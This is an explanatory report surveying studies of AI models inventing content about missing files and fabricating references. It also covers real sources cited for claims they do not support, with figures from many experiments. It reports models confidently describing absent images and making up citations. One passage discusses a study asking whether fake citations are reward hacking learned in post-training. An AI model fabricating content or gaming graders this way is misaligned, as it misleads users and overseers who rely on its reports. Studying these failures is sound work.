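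OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed it instead of reporting that the image was missing. An analyst who asks for "just the number" could cause the same error.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates than OpenAI did. The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about non-existent images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in tests of image understanding, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

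The low figure for GPT-5 in OpenAI's test and the high figures in *Mirage* do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI tested one type of question, and the missing charts closely resembled cases in GPT-5's training. *Mirage* covers a wider range of questions, so its results are probably a better guide to how models behave in unfamiliar situations.

Invented details can be harmful. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. It often replied that the image was normal or that it could not make a diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

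A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model saw the file. On six image tests, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with the images removed, because they could guess many answers from the wording of the questions. Similarly, a chatbot that never received the water report could guess that the report recommends lowering the pressure.

A newer Anthropic test covers missing files as well as images. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that refer to an absent attachment or contain a blank that someone forgot to fill in. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content on 93.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.8%, a gap of 10 prompts that could be chance. On average, these two 2026 models invented content for about one prompt in 14.

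### Matching the symptom to the cause

The experiments directly support four of the changes in this table: splitting a very long text, turning on reasoning, retrieving more passages for a strong model, and using the full text for comparisons. The others are inferences from the causes.

| Cause | What the user may see | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Long input and a broad question | Totals that are slightly off, or lists with items missing | Ask about one part at a time, and turn on the reasoning mode |
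| Similar passages close together | A real figure from the report, but for the wrong year or place | Name the year, place and unit in the question, and leave out old editions |
| Different wording | "The report does not say", although it does | Ask again in the report's own terms |
| A search that misses passages | A general rule without its definitions or exceptions, or a one-sided comparison | Supply the full text if it fits; if not, retrieve more passages and ask separately for definitions and exceptions |
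| A passage cut in two | Correct numbers under the wrong heading | Supply the whole table or page |
| Conflict with training | Standard advice in place of the document's own | Ask for the exact sentence behind the answer, and read it |
| No answer in the document | A precise figure that appears on no page | Say that "not stated" is an acceptable answer, and ask for the page number |
| A file that never arrived | A fluent summary that would suit any similar document | First ask for an exact sentence from a given page and check it, and don't demand "just the number" |

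## Experiments that ask models for references

The analyst's last request was for two published references, which the chatbot may write from memory even with the report attached. To measure how often models make up references, researchers ask a model for some and check each one. This gives a rate for one model and one prompt. Most of these experiments check only whether a work exists, not whether it supports the text.

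### An early count

Walters and Wilder (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had each model write short papers on 42 topics, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt told the model to act as an academic researcher and include at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder searched databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 references. When an article seemed invented, they also looked through the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

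Among the references the models gave, 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 and 18% of GPT-4's 414 did not exist. Both models did worst on book chapters, 70% of which were invented. A reference counted as real if its title and authors roughly matched an existing work, even if other details were wrong. Among these real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often in the year, volume or page numbers. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were therefore both real and free of such errors. The topics were broad and suited to a first-year student, so they were probably easier than most professional requests.

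### Later experiments

Later experiments used different tasks. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references related to a named paper in one of 40 fields of computer science. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 research questions and asked for a paragraph with five or eight references for each.

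In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, from AI to structural engineering. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from a passage of a biomedical paper and asked models to supply it. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* took its prompts from clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons.

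Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, set an easier task. They gave models the title and first author of a real paper and asked for its full record in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists.

| Experiment | Models | References checked | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 636 | No | 55% and 18% invented |
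| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 176 | Not requested | 20% invented |
| Xu and colleagues | 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 331,809 | Off and on | 14% to 95% invalid |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4, including GPT-4o | 17,443 | No | 16% to 55% invented, another 36% to 61% unresolved |
| Naser | 10, mostly small or mid-sized | 69,557 | No | 11% to 57% "hallucinated" |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, released from March 2023 to May 2026 | 24,518 responses | No | 10% to 98% invented |
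| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 | Default settings | 7% invented |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 2,793 | On | 49% with a wrong or missing detail |

### One reference, five verdicts

Part of the spread comes from how studies define an error. In the water example, the chatbot attributes a paper by Okafor and Brandt (2016) to Okafor and Bryant (2018). Suppose it gets the title and journal right and gives no identifier.

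| Experiment | How the rule applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Title and authors roughly match a real work | Real, with errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Only the title counts | Valid |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.60 for the title, 0.10 for one of two authors, 0 for the year and 0.05 for the journal make 0.75, and the pass mark is 0.85 | Unresolved |
| Naser | 60 for the title, 10 for one of two authors and 0 for the year make 70, and the pass mark is 80 | Hallucinated |
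| Topaz and colleagues | The title is real, but no identifier leads to the paper | Partial match |

Naser also recalculated the results with a pass mark of 65. Across all ten models, the share of "hallucinated" references fell from 42% to 17%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model under the stricter rule, it fell from 57% to 23%. A model with web search checked 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. The lower figures are therefore probably closer to the share that the models made up, and most of the rest are corrupted citations of real papers.

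This doesn't explain the high rates in *GhostCite*, because its rule already allows for errors in authors and years. Xu and colleagues also checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with the rejection of 392. Zhao and colleagues may have undercounted invented references, since 16 of the 35 "unresolved" references they checked by hand were invented and only four were clearly real.

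A strict rule for counting a reference as correct is still useful to someone who wants to paste the reference into a document. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 31% of responses named a real paper with a working identifier, but only 15% also had the right journal, year and authors.

### Which model, and whether it declines

In the same test, Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98% of its references. Whenever the test included several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. Newer models do not always invent fewer references. In Naser's results, the share of invented references fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate did not consistently decline.

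Topaz and colleagues found the lowest rate of invented references, 10%, in Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was low partly because the model declined 52% of the requests, explaining that it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it gave, 21% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented only 13%, so its references were more likely to exist. However, Sonnet 4.5 listed the authors correctly in only 29% of its verifiable references, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model overall, but it got every detail right in only 55% of its responses.

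### Records to copy from

Models seldom invent references when they can choose from a list. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested 11 models, each of which picked about ten papers from a set of records in the prompt. The average share of citations that matched no record was at most 1.2% for every model, and zero for five of them.

Web search is less dependable because the model has to find the right record first. In the BibTeX experiment, the models searched for 97% of the papers and got 84% of the fields right, but only 51% of the records were entirely correct. The most common error was a missing field (10% of all fields), while invented entries made up less than 2%.

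The models got 93% of the details right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, but 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the record partly from memory. They couldn't observe this directly, and some of the gap may be because databases and search engines are slow to list new papers. Gemini 3 Flash still got 83% right for the recent papers, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got less than 60%, so the quality of the search matters too.

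*GhostCite* found a slightly higher average share of invalid references with search on (55%) than with it off (53%), and GPT-5's share rose from 43% to 59%. This is weak evidence about what happens when a chatbot searches properly, because the researchers switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, through another company's interface, and told models to answer "based on your knowledge". Some models may not have searched at all.

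### Famous papers and obscure ones

Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three disorders with different amounts of published research. It invented 4 of 68 references on major depressive disorder (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%). Narrowing the question to digital treatments raised the rate from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder, but the rate for body dysmorphic disorder fell from 32% to 24%. Each of these last four percentages comes from a single review, and errors within a review may cluster, so the difference between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing than the effect of narrowing the question.

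Larger experiments support the same conclusion. In *GhostCite*, the average rate ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Naser found 27% for AI and language processing and 50% for structural engineering. Of the four fields, structural engineering is the closest to the analyst's water pipes.

References to recent papers are especially likely to be wrong, since a model can't remember a paper that appeared after its training data ends. *GhostCite* found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Zhao and colleagues told models to cite only papers from a set period, typically the five years to 2025. With that instruction, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm fell from 38% to 12%, although fewer than 2% of its references were dated outside the period. The analyst might therefore do better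 to ask for the standard work on leakage than for the latest.

The real references that models give are mostly to heavily cited work, because models memorise famous papers best. The confirmed papers in Naser's audit had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields are between 50 and 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because human authors also prefer well-known papers. A fairer comparison is with the references that human authors chose. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Algaba and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 and found that the median citation count was 1,326 higher for model-generated references than for the human authors' references.

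They also describe a test by Niimi (2025) of 100 references from GPT-4.1. References to papers with fewer than about 100 citations were mostly wrong, while those to papers with more than about 1,000 were nearly perfect. Much of the bias may therefore arise because models garble references to obscure papers, so that only those to famous papers pass a check. Models also cite the same papers repeatedly. In *GhostCite*, one paper on rendering 3D scenes, known as NeRF, accounted for 6% of all valid references on computer graphics. The analyst may therefore get a real reference to a well-known general work on leakage, with little about pressure and old iron mains.

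### What the prompt demands

Asking models for references is one cause of invented references. When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined the effect more closely by giving open-weight models, some only pretrained and others also post-trained, 900 questions on case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation.

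Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original base models, and the two effects differed by 48 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The cause may be that answers with sources earn better grades during post-training, whether or not anyone checks the sources. But Naboulsi points out that the models may just have become better at following prompts, and that only an experiment that changes the training rewards could settle the question.

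The number of references seems to matter less. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. Zhao and colleagues asked for a paragraph with five references and a survey with eight. From the paragraph to the survey, the share of references they could confirm rose from 38% to 48% for Claude Sonnet, barely changed for GPT-4o, and fell from 9% to 2% for the small model Qwen 2.5-14B. The type of text changed along with the number of references, so either could be responsible.

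Letting the model give fewer references than the user wants may matter more. The *GhostCite* prompt required an exact number and did not allow an empty list, explanations or apologies. It also asked for "realistic and credible" references, which a model could read as a request for plausible ones. Under these conditions, 51% of GPT-5's references were invalid. In Naser's audit, only 11% of the references from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, were invalid. GPT-5-mini gave about 3,600 references there, while most of the other models gave between 6,800 and 9,000 in response to the same prompts. It may have left out the papers it was unsure of, although the two experiments also differ in their subjects and rules. Smaller models may not use this freedom, since Naboulsi's models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it.

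Davis and Mahmoud (2026) compared strict and loose citation requirements in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against scholarly databases. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements led more often to unsupported claims in the text. With so few documents the finding is tentative, but it suggests that an analyst who stops asking for references won't necessarily get a more reliable answer, because the errors may move into the prose, where they are harder to check.

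### How an invented reference is put together

Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, had GPT-4 write a review of their own specialty, fertility preservation in men and boys, with five references for each section except the conclusion. Of the 25 references, nine were correct in every detail, 12 had a real title but errors in other details, and four were invented. The table examines one of the invented references part by part. A DOI is the identifier that a publisher assigns to an article.

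| Field | What GPT-4 wrote | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Shetty, Meistrich and Lipshultz | Real researchers in this field |
| Title | "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys: the role of the testis and potential alternatives" | No article has this title |
| Journal | *Pediatric Blood & Cancer* | A real journal |
| Volume and pages | 55(3), 399–401 | The usual format, for an article that doesn't exist |
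| DOI | A valid code that includes the journal's initials | It leads to a different article on fertility preservation, by other authors |

Nearly every part of the made-up reference passes a quick check on its own. A specialist would recognise the authors, and the DOI leads to a paper on the right subject. Readers can only tell that the reference is made up by searching for its exact title or comparing that title with the page the DOI opens.

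Other experiments found the same ingredients. Only 2% of the invented articles in Walters and Wilder's sample named a journal that doesn't exist. GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of its invented references on mental disorders, and 21 of these led to unrelated papers. Topaz and colleagues describe a real title from immunotherapy with the identifier of an economics paper. Since many identifiers contain running numbers, a made-up one can easily belong to something. (Models also invent web links, which need a different check.)

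Corrupted references often start with correct details and go wrong later. GPT-4 gave Safrai and Orwig the correct title, journal and first two authors of a guide to cross-border fertility care, then added four researchers who work in the field but didn't write it. In the 26-model test, about half of the verifiable references had a wrong author list, typically with the right first author and invented co-authors. Gemini 3 Flash gave a well-known conference paper the right number of pages but listed them as 539–547 instead of 548–556.

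Models seem to make up these references themselves rather than repeat fabricated ones from their training data. Topaz and colleagues took 50 of their 69 passages from published papers that contained a fabricated reference. When the models invented a reference for one of these passages, it usually differed from the published one.

### Models released since mid-2026

The newest model in any of these experiments dates from May 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models, so the published rates describe older models. The 26-model test does show signs of improvement. Its five models from 2026 invented 35% of their references, compared with 55% for all the models, and got every detail right in 32% of responses, compared with 15%.

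The closest evidence for newer models comes from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked whether the sections they cited exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one section out of 4,940, Gemini 4 Argon one out of 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.2%. These rates are a poor guide to how the same models would handle the analyst's request. A country has far fewer statutes than there are papers, and their sections are numbered, so a wrong guess often matches a real section, whereas a made-up title almost never matches a real paper.

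## Studies of real sources that do not support what they are cited for

A chatbot that searches the web can copy references from pages it finds instead of composing them from memory, so it is more likely to give the analyst real ones. But the sources may not support the claims the chatbot cites them for. In the water example, a search would find the leakage paper by Okafor and Brandt, and the chatbot would get the title, year and link right, but it could still cite the paper as evidence about pipe bursts. An analyst who opened the link would see a paper about water pressure and might stop checking there.

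In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web and write reports with citations. Only one of 2,159 link checks failed, and 94% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 48% of the claims they were cited for.

### How researchers grade support

A grader splits an answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, opens the sources, and decides whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all. Each step involves choices that affect the score.

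Suppose the chatbot writes that leakage fell in all twelve towns and stayed low for five years, but the cited paper confirms only the fall. A judge following the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a test of long AI-written reports, would mark this as partial support. The judge separately records whether other sources show the claim to be true, so a citation doesn't get a better grade just because the claim is true.

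It is hard to pair claims with sources when one citation ends a paragraph of several sentences, because it may cover all of them or only the last. Onweller and colleagues' software applies the citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If the citation was intended only for the last sentence, the earlier ones will probably count as unsupported.

Researchers often summarise the grades with two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Here is an invented answer with five claims and six citations, A to F:

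| Claim | Citations | What the grader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pressure reduces leakage | A | A supports the claim |
| Lower pressure halves pipe bursts | B | B measured leakage, not bursts |
| Leakage fell in all twelve towns and stayed low for five years | C, D | C confirms the fall, and D the five years |
| Iron mains burst more often in cold winters | E, F | E supports the claim, but F is about plastic pipes |
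| Most companies lower the pressure only at night | None | Nothing to check |

The citations fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations (A, C, D and E) help support their claims, so precision is 67%. A stricter grader might judge each citation alone and give no credit for partial support. C and D would then fail, lowering recall to 40% and precision to 33%.

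Either measure can be misleading on its own. If the chatbot deleted citations B and F, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%, although the answer would make the same claims. If it added ten irrelevant citations, recall would not change.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human graders to measure citation precision and recall. Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 58.7%, while NeevaAI had 72.0% and 67.6%. Bing Chat's citations were therefore more likely to support its claims, but it left more claims without full support. Across all the search engines tested, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, according to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

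Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They therefore asked specialists to judge claims from AI-written reports against the wider literature. Each specialist had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field.

Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly, so they must have misjudged between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors. Even an expert who reads carefully can therefore miss a plausible misstatement.

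### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested seven LLMs on 800 common medical questions. Its software, SourceCheckup, judged 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. Some sources contradicted the statements they were cited for. Doctors who independently assessed the answers reached similar results.

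Even with web search, GPT-4o's sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If the errors were independent, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of answers with five statements would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless they were very short, the unsupported statements must have clustered in some of them. Someone who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has good reason to check the rest.

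Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) reports that leading models often cite the wrong medical papers, but it concerns a different error from the one covered in this section. The report summarises a preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Of the errors, 77% were "misattributions" and only 0.6% were outright inventions.

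Yesil Science describes the trend as real papers being cited for claims they do not contain, but it also says that a misattribution in this study is a reference whose PubMed number leads to a different article. If the title and authors belong to a real paper, that is a corrupted citation. Comparing a reference with PubMed can reveal a wrong number but not whether the paper supports the sentence. The study gives no rate for unsupported citations, but it is good evidence that these models rarely invented references when they could search, since fewer than two references in 1,000 were invented.

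### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* tested three tools that search legal databases: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. It also tested GPT-4 without search. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, call a correct answer with an unsupported citation "misgrounded".

They used 202 questions, copying 40 from an existing legal test and bar exam practice material and writing or adapting the rest. Eighty of the 202 were general research questions, 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so their set, unlike GDP.pdf, could not be limited to questions that the models failed. They then graded the answers by hand.

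Each legal tool hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either refusing to answer or giving no source for a key point.

These hallucination rates combine misgrounded answers with incorrect ones, so the rate of misgrounded answers alone is lower. The study checked sources only for correct answers, so a wrong answer whose citation also didn't support it counted only as incorrect. The rates therefore don't show how often a cited case fails to support the text. The study was published in 2025, but the tests date from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis has since replaced the version tested.

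One answer from Lexis+ AI shows how a sound-looking citation can mislead. The tool applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It did not cite *Casey* itself, but linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned. The list of citations even showed a positive symbol next to *Reynolds*. A lawyer who checked only whether the cited case was still valid would have found nothing wrong. (The researchers found this example in an early trial and left it out of their rates.)

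### Long reports from deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web in many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as agents of this kind on 130 research questions. An LLM judge compared each claim with the cited page and failed it if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. These are the results for seven of the models:

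| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims that the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A working link is almost no evidence that the source supports the claim. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links in the table but one of the lowest support rates. Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

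The researchers also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make per report. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of 2 calls, 46% with a limit of 10, and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell much less, from 80% to 74% and then 58%. At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic, so a reader who checked only links and topics would not have noticed the decline.

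The experiment shows that more searching did not improve support. Onweller and colleagues suggest that too much information overloads the models, but the experiment does not show that this was the reason. More searching probably also leads to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. If the longer reports put one citation after several sentences, the pairing rule would lower their scores further. A report based on two calls is also likely to contain few citations, which makes the starting figures less certain.

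Other tests of research agents give very different rates. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) checks whether the page at a cited link supports the claim, and *DeepTRACE* (2025) audits public search and research products. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave three models unsolved biomedical questions and used LLM judges to grade 4,649 of their citations to existing sources.

| Test | Share of claims or citations with support |
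|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
| *DeepTRACE* | 31% to 79%, depending on the product |
| Onweller and colleagues | 24% to 77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 37% with full support, another 47% with partial support |

The figures for *DeepResearch Bench* come from Rao and colleagues, who note that this kind of grading assumes the links can be opened. They also describe DRACO, a 2026 test built from 100 tasks that people had given to the search company Perplexity. The best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality.

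Much of this spread may come from how the graders treat partial support. In *OpenBioRQ*, the support rate is 37% if partial support counts as failure and 84% if it counts as success. The 37% is probably too low, because its judges read only each paper's title and abstract and could not give full credit to a claim confirmed only by a table inside the paper.

The choice of judge mattered less. GLM-5.1 judged that 16% of the sources did not support the claim at all, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 11% did not. Both ranked GLM-5.1's own citations as the worst of the three models', although there were only 97 of them.

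None of the tests in the table included the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models. The tests suggest that citations are much more likely to have a working link than to support the claim they are cited for, but they are weaker evidence of how often today's agents miscite a source.

### Opinions turned into facts

A chatbot may take a claim from a source but restate it in a form the source doesn't support. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested for this in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They compared ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on the kind of work journalists do with documents. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them.

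The researchers collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a specific request for the arguments in one court case, with testimony, data and page numbers. Each tool answered every question using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could not take more than 100. One of the researchers then checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

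Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The researchers advise newsrooms to prefer tools that require citations, but this comparison only weakly supports that advice. NotebookLM's rate is based on two flawed answers out of 15, so the difference could be due to chance. The errors clustered in this study too, with an average of four hallucinations in each of Gemini's flawed answers and 1.5 in each of ChatGPT's.

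Most of the errors were not invented facts. Several answers did contain made-up quotations, and ChatGPT wrongly described the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned. But two subtler errors dominated:

- The tools turned someone's opinion into a plain statement. A senator's view at a hearing became a fact about TikTok's dangers, and worries that a news article had quoted became the tool's own assertions.
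- They described the documents in ways that the text did not support, for example by saying that an article was "written for a general audience".

In the water example, suppose the report says that the fire service thinks lower pressure would leave too little water for hydrants, and that the engineers disagree. The chatbot cites the right page but states the fire service's view as fact. A grader who looks only for the statement will find it there and may pass it. Rashkin and colleagues' test catches the error, because an ordinary reader would not agree that "according to the report" the hydrants would run short.

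Hagar and colleagues therefore recommend checking who made a claim as carefully as names and numbers. Their sample covered one topic and had one annotator, so it is better evidence of what these errors look like than of how common they are.

### Likely causes

One likely cause is that a model generates a statement first and then attaches whichever source looks suitable. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which reflects the document the model relied on. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were not faithful.

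Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered questions from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage that the sentence did not cite, and asked the question again.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

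The citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) on questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions based on other web pages. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so the four words must have caused these changes. Three search agents built from the same model did no better overall, although they had been trained further with rewards for correct answers.

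The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which source a small model cites. It does not show that 13% of the model's ordinary citations are wrong. The citation to the article about Ledger was right until the researchers altered another passage, and the altered passage did contain part of the claim. That the same thing happens in large commercial models is only an inference, but it would explain why their citations so often lead to pages on the right topic that lack the specific fact.

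A second possible cause is that models use abstracts instead of full papers. Many papers are paywalled, so a search may return only the abstract, which tends to give the main result without its conditions. The abstract of a leakage study might report that lower pressure cut leakage by a third, while the full paper adds that this happened only in towns with plastic pipes. A chatbot given only the abstract could cite the paper to support lowering the pressure in old iron mains.

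This explanation is still conjecture, because none of the studies above compared models given only the abstract with models given the whole paper. Deep research systems that divide the work among several agents could lose details in a similar way, because one agent may write from another's notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes testing this by sampling sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and recording which agents make citation mistakes.

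Models may also rely on secondary sources, as Lexis+ AI did when it took the *Casey* standard from a later case. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Graders who check whether a source supports a claim can also miss this error. If a chatbot cited Yesil Science for the claim that leading models now cite real papers for statements those papers don't contain, a grader would find the claim in the post and record full support. The grader would have to read past the post's opening paragraphs or open the preprint to discover that the researchers had checked PubMed numbers.

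## Audits of fabricated citations in papers, court filings and reports

The experiments described so far count the bad references that models produce. Audits count the smaller number that get past authors, who may check a list before submitting it, and editors, reviewers or opposing lawyers, who may check it afterwards. If the analyst pastes "Harrow and Lindqvist (2019)" into a report and no colleague looks it up before publication, an auditor could still find the error.

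### Measuring a rise in unmatched references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who asked models for references.) The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

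Their software took the title from each reference and looked for it in an index built from two large databases of academic papers. It found 95.1% of the titles. A small language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

A reference that fails all these steps may still be real, because it may cite an obscure work that no database lists, or the software may have garbled its title. The researchers therefore used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply, and they count only the rise as hallucinated. If an archive received a million references a month and the unmatched rate rose from 1% to 1.4%, the researchers would attribute 4,000 of the 14,000 unmatched references to language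 models, but they couldn't tell which 4,000.

These are the results for August 2025:

| Archive | Subjects | References examined, 2020 to 2025 | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
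| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a random 10% of papers. At a rate of 0.27%, that sample would contain only about 750 hallucinated references in an average month, so the figure of 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive.

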